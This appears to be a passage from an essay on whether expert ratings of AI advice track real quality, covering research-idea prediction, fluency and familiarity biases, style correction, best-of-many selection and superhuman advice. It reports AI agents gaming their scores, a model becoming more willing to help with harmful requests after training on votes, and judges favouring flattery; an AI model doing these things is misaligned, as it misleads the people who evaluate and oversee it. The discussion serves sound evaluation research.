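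Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the study provides little evidence about the ideas of current models. The weak relationship between early and late scores is more likely to still hold, because it depends on the reviewers.

### Predicting which of two ideas worked

The execution study used reviewers to judge the results, but many AI methods can be compared by their scores on standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and counted the one that did better on most tests as the winner. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% without the training.

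For 45 of the pairs, five researchers with relevant experience also predicted the winner, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 (60%), but this figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs. The standard error of each score is about seven percentage points, so 45 pairs are too few to be confident that the system is better than the experts, though the majority's true accuracy is unlikely to be much above 63%.

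The researchers agreed with their own majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person counts as part of the majority they are compared with, and the larger side contains 3.44 of the five on average. The researchers did share some views about what works, but those views didn't help them identify which options worked better.

If an evaluator had graded advisers against this panel's choices, an adviser that predicted every experiment correctly would have scored 49%, about the same as one that guessed.

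Published papers mostly report that a new method beats older ones, so a system tested on pairs of ideas from these papers could do well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was similarly accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the execution study, and it picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time.

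Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its reasoning was right on about 71%.

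The 77.1% probably overstates how well the model would predict new research. The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could have learned from the training pairs which kinds of method later succeeded. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with very close scores, which are the hardest to predict. But they report that the model's predictive ability extends to newer ideas from other fields and to the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected.

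Both trained models learned from results instead of opinions, which keeps a judge from inheriting the experts' mistakes. This training requires thousands of past results, and no ministry has 6,000 pairs of stockpiling plans with records that show which plan in each pair saved more lives.

### Citations as a substitute for results

Where ideas have no common test, researchers sometimes measure success by citations. *TastyBench*, an early research update posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. All the papers were about training language models by rewarding good answers. Models then read short summaries without the results and chose between pairs of papers. These choices produced a second ranking, which the test compared with the citation ranking.

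Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all bad at this ranking task. Even when Gemini had each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results, it produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one.

These scores are hard to interpret because *TastyBench* has no human scores to compare them with. *TastyBench* also points out that citation speed may reflect authors' fame or access to computing power, and that a sample of published papers leaves out most ideas that failed. Citations are also partly another form of expert opinion. A researcher who cites a paper has usually thought about it for longer than a reviewer with half an hour, but popular methods attract citations whether or not they are the best.

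### AI research scored by results

When a research problem has a measurable goal, evaluators can score an adviser by how much progress its advice produces toward that goal. *TasteVal* uses this method, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight problems, and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design experiments. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

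In *TASTE*, Claude Opus 5 matched researchers' preferences on only 51% of pairs, no better than guessing. But on four of the *TasteVal* problems it was about as efficient as the best expert (1.12 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.85). An evaluator who saw only the *TASTE* result would have underestimated how well the model can run a research project.

This doesn't show that the preferences in *TASTE* are wrong. Choosing a project and running one are different skills, and in *TasteVal* the model also sees a score after every experiment, so it can correct its mistakes. Other researchers shared the preferences in *TASTE* an estimated 77% of the time.

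That feedback matters a good deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on the same four problems, Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, to 0.54 times that of experts who had seen their scores. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but a ministry's adviser works in conditions much more like the hidden-scoring version.

The strongest human attempts also handled chance variation better. They began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for an improvement. Neither the human submissions nor any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified used a wholly new component, so the test mostly rewards skill at combining and adjusting known methods.

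Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared AI and human ideas. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and benchmarks measured how much the behaviour had improved. 28 researchers who had published on these problems spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues implemented all 30 ideas faithfully.

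The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the AI agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never learned how it did. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the top score would still be expected to fall about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. Luck doesn't fully explain the result, because the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours.

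A second experiment is more informative about the value of expert direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. A good starting point may not matter much when agents can test many methods in two days, because the results soon show which direction to pursue, but it would matter far more to someone who gets only one attempt.

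The agents' results also provide a small test of whether methods rated as novel work better. In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that a model judge rated as novel. In a separate audit, the winning method was much better than the usual method at reducing power-seeking, but worse at reducing flattery.

Measured results can mislead too. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The study's safeguard missed these losses because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of those methods won, but a developer who scores advice by results still has to choose carefully which results to measure and check how the adviser achieves them.

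### Business advice in Kenya

Strategic advice is harder to test, because the recipient has to decide what to do with it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide.

The trial found no clear effect on average revenues or profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made businesses that were already struggling do nearly 10% worse and may have made the strongest do over 15% better. The estimates for these two groups are less certain than the overall result, though the difference between them was fairly large.

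The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes this to weaker owners lacking the judgment to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. Inexperience may also have contributed, since 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

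Suppose an adviser makes ten suggestions, five that would each raise profits by 3% and five that would each lower them by 3%. An owner who follows four good suggestions and one bad one gains about 9%, and an owner who does the reverse loses about 9%. A panel rating the list would give it the same mark in both cases. The ministry's officials are in a similar position if a memo mixes sound proposals with bad ones and they can't tell which is which.

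The trial tested whether having an adviser helped, not whether better-rated advice helped more. To test the second question, researchers would need to have experts rate many suggestions, then randomly assign the suggestions to owners. The trial also used GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Anderson (2026) registered a newer trial in June 2026, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, which gives half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala a customised AI mentor. It will track the entrepreneurs' business practices and performance over several surveys.

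### Public policy

There seems to be very little evidence on whether highly rated advice works better in public policy. None of the policy evaluations described earlier, from the care-home recommendations to the ten papers on Chinese social security, carried out the advice and measured what happened. The closest case is the pandemic forecasting tournament, where later research supported only part of the forecasters' ranking of policies.

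National plans will probably always be hard to test this way, but many smaller policies are easier. The ministry could ask AI systems for 100 different plans to raise flu vaccination at local clinics and have its epidemiologists rate them all. After removing any unsafe plans, it could randomly assign each remaining plan to two clinics and compare vaccination rates at the end of winter. Trying 100 plans at two clinics each would test the ratings better than trying ten plans at 20 clinics each, because ten plans are too few to show whether the higher-rated ones do better.

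A test like this would take one winter and probably cost much less than a bad stockpile. It would show whether the epidemiologists can recognise a good vaccination plan, though not whether they can recognise a good stockpiling plan.

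## Why fluent and conventional advice is rated highly

If the ministry's epidemiologists are poor at recognising good vaccination plans, something other than quality must have led them to give one plan an 8 and another a 5. Two likely influences are how easily a plan reads and how closely it resembles plans they already know. Raters may take smooth writing as a sign of careful thinking, and they may like what is familiar. Training an adviser on their ratings makes the problem worse, because the adviser learns to write smooth, familiar plans whether or not its advice improves.

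### A lecture with no content

In the best-known experiment on fluency, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture in 1973 as "Dr. Fox" on game theory in medical education, a subject the actor knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes a lecture full of double talk, false logic and contradictions, which 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators heard on three occasions. They found it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture* that nine said they had read Dr. Fox's publications.

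There was no second lecture to compare it with, so the experiment couldn't show how much the delivery mattered. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, in either a lively or a flat style. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test:

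| Lecture | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| **Lively, 26 points** | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| **Lively, 14 points** | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| **Lively, 4 points** | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| **Flat, 26 points** | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| **Flat, 14 points** | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| **Flat, 4 points** | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with the most content 14 points higher than the one with the least. When the delivery was lively, the gap was only four points and not statistically significant, although the students' test scores still differed. With about 35 students per lecture, the standard error of the four-point gap is over three points, so the students may have noticed the missing content a little.

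The table also shows that students who watched the lively lecture with four points did as well on the test as those who watched the flat lecture with 26. They rated their lecture slightly higher, which was reasonable if the aim was to learn. Ware and Williams caution that a lively lecturer may have made students try harder on the test instead of teaching them more.

Later work suggested the effect was narrower. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two such studies. When students had an incentive to learn, a lively delivery raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and fuller content raised their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. Without an incentive, delivery influenced every rating more than content did. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*,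 showed students the original video and got the same high ratings. But when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no.

So people can enjoy a lecture while knowing it is empty. Whether their ratings reflect that knowledge depends on the question they are asked and how much they care about the answer. An epidemiologist who has ten minutes per memo and will never have to carry out the plan is probably more like the students who had no incentive.

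### Length, lists and confidence

Most recent evidence on fluency comes from people comparing chatbot answers, usually on everyday questions. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked questions and voted between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

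People may rate AI answers partly on features they don't list among the things they want, such as length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities, such as being factual, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and signs of refusal were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures meant to capture the seven qualities, partly because those measures were crude. People's stated priorities did bear some relation to their ratings, since those who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other people saw as strong on it.

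The size of the length effect varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a weak relationship between an answer's length and its chance of being chosen.

Recent evidence on tone is scarcer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite earlier work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The French government's chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), warns that users who vote on answers may favour long, confident ones over cautious ones with similar information. Tone could matter more than length in policy advice. A memo that says the mixed plan "will keep hospitals within capacity" reads better than one that says it probably will if enough carers stay healthy, but the second is more useful to a minister. Raters who can't check the claim may still rate the first memo higher.

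### Correcting for style

Evaluators usually correct for style with a regression. They record which answer won each comparison and how the two differed in length, headings, list items and bold text. They then estimate the effect of each difference together with the strength of each model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in list items) + …

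The estimated strengths compare models as if their answers looked alike. In the second round of voting in *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.39 per standard deviation of difference. Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation would therefore win about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the first round, the coefficient was 0.17, or about 54%, and could have been zero, while lists and bold text mattered more. A correction estimated from one set of votes may therefore be wrong for another.

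The correction can change the result. Before it was applied, NVIDIA's version of its own model was rated highest, with 1,182 points, and the best agent-trained version had 1,161. Afterward the two were level, and the spread among the ten agents' models had shrunk from 365 points to 208.

But a regression can't separate useful length from padding. If one adviser's memos are longer because they cover what happens when home carers fall ill, the correction wrongly lowers the adviser's rating. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure, and a confident tone is harder to measure than the amount of bold text.

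*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem with controlled pairs of answers. A model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. People don't seem to want extra words that add nothing, which suggests that many of the long answers in *RSI Arena* won because they had more content.

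AI raters did worse than people on the same pairs. Developers often train a reward model to predict human preferences, then use it to score another model's answers during training. The reward models' choices had a correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated features. General-purpose models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

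Reward models may learn this from reasonable human choices. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people picked that answer 65.5% of the time, perhaps because answers with lists were often better organised. The reward model is trained only on which answer people picked, not on why, so it can learn to reward lists that organise nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the exaggerated version loses. This modestly reduced the share of pairs on which the reward models conflicted with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

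### Familiar text

Familiarity is harder to isolate, because familiar text is also easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measure it with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict ordinary text but has had no training on ratings. Text that the base model considers probable is typical of what people write. They assume that a rating has this form:

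rating = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

If α is above zero, raters give higher marks to more typical text even when it is no more useful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get a higher mark for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each plus or minus 0.07.

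The same model predicts what happens when a developer trains on such ratings. In the standard method, the developer rewards high ratings but penalises the adviser for drifting too far from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. The best an adviser can do is then to give each answer a probability proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is above 1, answers that were already common become more so. Suppose three pandemic plans are equally good and the base model recommends them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Treating each plan as a single text, training would change the shares like this:

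| | Large stockpile | Mixed plan | Vaccine research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model (γ = 1)** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **α equal to β (γ = 2)** | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| **α four times β (γ = 5)** | 97% | 3% | About 0.01% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce an adviser that nearly always recommends the same plan. The adviser can still produce other plans if asked. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for a single answer. The ministry could likewise ask for five plans.

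I am cautious about applying the α estimates to policy advice. They are good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but much weaker evidence that experts favour familiar plans. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the extra helpfulness may have been real. A base model's probabilities also depend on wording at least as much as on ideas. A smoothly written memo proposing a strange plan consists mostly of ordinary sentences, so it might well look more typical than a clumsy memo proposing the usual plan.

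### Grant reviewers and journal editors

Studies of peer review address that question more directly, but their results conflict. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a medical school and assigned reviewers to proposals at random. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had not appeared together in earlier research. Across 2,130 reviews, highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field.

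*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found no such penalty at journals. It examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists. Journals were 6.5 percentage points more likely to accept manuscripts in the most novel fifth than those in the least novel fifth. Conventionality, measured separately, helped more, with a difference of 16.3 points. The most successful papers combined a few unusual elements with a mostly familiar background.

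Much of the difference probably arises because journal reviewers can see the results of a strange idea, whereas grant reviewers have to imagine whether it will work. Authors may also abandon their least successful novel projects before submitting a paper. A policy memo is much more like a grant proposal, so the penalty Boudreau and colleagues found seems the better guide to how a panel would treat it.

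However, some evidence suggests that reviewers favor novel ideas over conventional ones, even for plans that nobody has tried. The researchers in *TASTE* tended to prefer proposals that models rated as novel. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered novel, including AI ideas that later lost their lead over human ideas when researchers carried them out. Reviewers may like an idea that seems fresh but still mark down one so unusual that they can't relate it to anything they know. The preference for fresh ideas may be stronger in AI research, where people expect novelty, than in a health ministry.

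None of these studies shows that the lower marks in the grant competition were mistaken. If proposals with unusual combinations of topics fail more often, a careful reviewer should score them lower.

### The same strategy for every company

Advisers can favour convention too. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested seven leading models on seven common business dilemmas. In each dilemma, the models had to choose between two options, such as offering something distinctive or competing on price, using AI to assist workers or to replace them, and planning for the long or short term. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers ran about 15,000 such simulations on models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

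The researchers varied the company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the instructions, from an open question to a request for pros and cons. On most dilemmas, the models' choices didn't vary with the company's situation, as they should have if the models had been responding to it. The models nearly always chose to be distinctive, to assist workers and to think long term. The summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* gives one exception, the choice between exploring new opportunities and exploiting existing strengths, on which the models differed from one another. When allowed to avoid choosing, the models often recommended both options.

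Adding detail about the company had little effect. The newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief reports that the added detail shifted the recommendations by about 11%. Romasanta and colleagues call the result "trendslop" and attribute it to the models' training text, in which "augmentation" sounds modern and "commoditization" sounds like failure.

The study shows that the advice was uniform. No company followed the advice and no panel rated it, so the study did not test whether it would fail or whether it would be rated highly. Uniform advice can be the most accurate available. Suppose that being distinctive is the better strategy for 70% of companies. An adviser that always recommends it is right 70% of the time. One that recommends it to a random 70% of companies is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, although its advice looks more tailored. Tailoring helps only if the adviser can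 tell which companies are the exceptions.

The results are still worrying because some of the company details should have changed the advice. A firm about to run out of cash may need to focus on the next three months. If it gets advice to think long term, in the same words a model generates for a profitable conglomerate, the advice probably doesn't take the firm's position into account.

Part of the uniformity may come from models rarely varying their choices, rather than from fashion. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, even when asked to choose evenly among several. A model that only slightly favours one strategy might therefore recommend it nearly every time. That would explain why each model repeats itself, but not why models from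 different companies repeat the same strategies. The text they all learned from is a likely cause of that, and ratings by people with similar tastes may be another.

### Picking the best-rated draft

Choosing advice by its ratings raises the ratings more than the quality. Suppose an adviser writes several drafts of the stockpiling memo and the ministry keeps the one its panel marks highest. Each mark is the sum of the draft's quality and its appeal, meaning anything that pleases raters without making the advice more useful. Suppose also that quality and appeal are unrelated and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, centered on 50 for quality and zero for appeal.

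A single draft gets an average mark of 50 and has an average quality of 50, so the marks are fair. But to come first among many, a draft needs an unusually high total, and the easiest way to get one is to be above average on both parts. Because quality and appeal vary equally, each supplies half of the winner's lead:

| Drafts written | Winner's mark | Winner's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
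| **10** | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| **100** | 85 | 68 | 18 |
| **1,000** | 96 | 73 | 23 |

Choosing by marks is still worthwhile, since the best-marked of the 100 drafts is much better than a random one, but its mark of 85 is 18 points too high. Having a new panel mark it would remove the excess if it came from random error, but not if it came from tastes that all epidemiologists share.

Choosing the best-marked draft improves quality even less when the drafts are similar in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of only 3, the best-marked of 100 drafts gets a mark of 76 but has a quality of 52, so it has been selected almost entirely for its appeal. This is likely to be common, because a capable adviser's drafts will mostly be competent.

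Quality can also fall when it conflicts with appeal. Suppose a frank warning that the mixed plan depends on healthy carers raises a memo's quality by 4 points but makes it less reassuring, which lowers its appeal by 8. The version without the warning will always get a higher mark. An evaluator who uses the marks only to pick between drafts loses one warning, but a developer who trains on them teaches the adviser to leave such warnings out of all its later drafts. Some mistakes that reviewers miss can also survive, because removing them doesn't raise the mark.

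*RSI Arena* included a small test of training on votes. After the first round, each AI agent received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it. Eight of the ten models did better in the second round of votes relative to NVIDIA's version, after the correction for style. Their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. The changes in votes showed no clear relation to the changes in test scores (a correlation of −0.19), but with only ten models, even a moderate correlation could go undetected.

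The model that gained most had been the lowest rated. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508, and it closed most of a 207-point gap. Much of that was probably real improvement, since a fifth of its old answers had been shorter than 150 characters. Not every agent relied on longer answers. One model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, and the best agent-trained model kept its place while its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

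Another model gained 68 points, and its score on a test of willingness to help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. People who vote on answers to their own ordinary questions would be unlikely to notice that change.

### When the raters have a point

Ease of reading is often part of what makes advice good. A minister who can't follow a memo can't use it, and may misapply the parts that seem clear. In Ware and Williams's experiment, lively delivery raised test scores for the lecture with the most content by three points. Among the lively lectures, increasing the number of teaching points from 4 to 26 raised scores by the same amount. An evaluator who discounted everything related to style would have missed the benefit of delivery.

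Conventional advice has a similar defence. Many people have tried a conventional plan, so its usual failures are known and staff may already have the skills to carry it out. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models. One question was where to put $10,000. Of the answers that named an investment, 98% named an index fund, which holds a small share of many companies.

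Conventional investment advice seems to help people. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied American investors whose wealth platform introduced an AI assistant. Those who used it moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual shares to index funds. Baldinger estimates that this reduced the expected return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios. A rater would therefore have been wrong to mark the assistant down for being unoriginal.

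Index funds suit most savers even if their neighbours buy them too. Business strategy is different, because companies that all follow the same advice on how to be distinctive may end up looking alike. Choosing a degree can have the same problem. Computer science was the recommendation in 90% of the answers from Collier's models, and a degree is worth less in a crowded job market. Stockpiling has some of this problem too, since ministries that all follow the conventional target have to compete for the same drugs when a pandemic begins. How well a plan worked when few people followed it may be a poor guide to how well it works when everyone does.

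### Evidence that would separate judgment from bias

To test the effect of fluency, evaluators could give some officials a polished memo and others a plain one with the same content. They could then ask both groups which facts would change the recommendation, or have them apply the plan to a new outbreak. The polished memo deserves its higher rating if its readers do better on these tasks, but if they only like it more, the difference in rating is a bias. Confidence needs a different test, because tone changes what a memo claims. Evaluators can check whether the adviser's confident predictions come true more often than its cautious ones.

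The best evidence on whether raters favor conventional plans would come from carrying out plans that they scored equally. In the ministry's proposed trial of 100 vaccination plans, evaluators could compare the usual and unusual plans that scored about 7. If the unusual plans raised vaccination by more, the epidemiologists had scored them too low. If the unusual plans did worse, the result would be harder to interpret. When ratings are noisy, a plan from a generally weaker group is more likely to have scored 7 by luck, so it would tend to do worse than its score suggests even if the raters were unbiased.

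When nobody can carry out the plans, evaluators can still test advisers and raters by changing the labels or the facts. They can describe a strategy without its fashionable name and see whether the adviser still recommends it or raters still like it. They can also change the one fact the usual answer depends on. In the stockpiling memo, they could replace the influenza virus with a coronavirus that the ministry's antivirals don't affect. An adviser that still recommended the large stockpile, or a panel that still gave the recommendation an 8, would be relying on the usual answer without checking whether it fits the case.

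## Advice that is better than its raters

Changing the virus in the memo tests the adviser only because the epidemiologists already know how the recommendation should change. They can't write such a test for a point the adviser understands better than they do. If AI systems become better at pandemic planning than the people who rate them, some of their best recommendations will look like mistakes to the raters, who will probably score them that way.

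### The argument from superior advice

The worry has four steps:

1. Advice that is better than the experts' own will sometimes differ from what they would recommend.
2. The experts can't always tell whether such a departure is an improvement or an error.
3. When they can't, a score based on their opinion can't separate the two.
4. No result arrives in time to correct the score.

An adviser that always makes the panel's choice is only as accurate as the panel, so a more accurate adviser must sometimes disagree with it. The best of the three invented advisers described earlier disagreed with its panel on 24 questions out of 100. But if the epidemiologists are right on 95% of questions, an adviser can improve on their choices in only the other 5%. Advice can also be better without recommending anything different. If the memo recommends the mixed plan the panel already favours, but also includes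 the number of nurses the plan needs, which the panel hadn't worked out, the panel will probably see the improvement.

When advice improves on what experts believe, they can recognise this more easily in some cases than in others. Suppose the memo rejects the large stockpile because a pandemic like that of 1918 would overwhelm hospitals even if everyone with symptoms got the drugs. An epidemiologist who had never considered this can follow the calculation and change their mind. Now suppose the adviser recommends buying almost no antivirals, because thousands of weak clues in the scientific literature together suggest that the next virus will resist them. No single clue is convincing and nobody on the panel can weigh them all, so the panel would probably reject the recommendation whether it was brilliant or absurd.

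Most cases lie in between. Suppose an adviser departs from expert opinion in 100 memos, and half of the departures are improvements and half are mistakes. If the panel approves 60% of the improvements and 20% of the mistakes, it approves 40 memos, of which 30 are improvements. A departure that the panel approves therefore has a 75% chance of being an improvement, up from 50% before the rating. If the panel approves both kinds equally often, its approval doesn't help tell them apart. The third step is therefore too strong as a general claim, since ratings are informative whenever experts approve improvements more often than mistakes. But the ministry can't measure either approval rate without knowing which departures were improvements.

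Results would provide that knowledge, but results for the stockpile may take decades, and even a pandemic would show only how the chosen plan performed. The fourth step is false for a plan to raise flu vaccination at local clinics, because the ministry could have results by spring.

### Move 37

In a famous case from the game of Go, the first two steps held and the fourth did not. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge of the board than professionals normally would. Professionals commenting on the game found the move very strange, and some took it for a mistake. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and won the match 4–1.

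If a panel of professionals had scored each move as AlphaGo played it, they would probably have given move 37 a low mark. They would have corrected their mistake a few hours later, when the game ended with an undisputed winner.

Even so, the win is only weak evidence about that one move, since a player can make a bad move and still win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the same point about chess, where people can easily see whether a program won but can't reliably judge its individual moves. Professionals came to admire move 37 partly because they could study how the stone helped AlphaGo later in the game.

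In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move and AlphaGo misjudged the position. Several of its next moves looked like blunders and were, and it lost the game. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strangest moves would have been wrong three days later. Move 37 shows that experts can mistake a superior choice for an error, but because people remember it for having worked, it doesn't show how often an apparent error is a superior choice.

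### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Many tasks don't end in a clear result, as a game does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe. It calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear evaluation criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, although nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed.

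Their historical example is the aether, an invisible medium that most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists abandoned it after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed closely and marked down any proposal to do without the aether. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, and that it could come too late in AI safety, where the first clear sign of a mistake may be a catastrophe.

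Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to find. One is optimisation pressure. Suppose the developer of the adviser with 50 improvements and 50 mistakes trains it to stop producing anything the panel rejects. The 40 mistakes the panel noticed disappear, and so do the 20 improvements it missed. The adviser is now better on average, with 30 improvements and 10 mistakes. But the panel approves all 40 memos, so another review by the same panel would find none of the remaining mistakes.

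AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Experts who choose a plan before reading the memo can still help catch such mistakes, because they are unlikely to make the same ones and will often disagree with the adviser as a result. They are much less likely to expose a mistake that they and the adviser both learned from the same textbook.

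Some AI arguments may be impossible for people to follow because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. One example would be the case against antivirals that is built from thousands of weak clues.

The remaining reasons are that AI systems can produce far more research than people can, and that their studies are more likely to share hidden flaws, because the same models with the same training produce them. Suppose a memo cites ten simulations in favour of the mixed plan, each with a 30% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about six in a million. If all ten assume that people caring for patients at home stay healthy, and that assumption has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 30%. Even if every simulation calculates correctly from its assumptions,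 the panel could still be far too confident after reading them.

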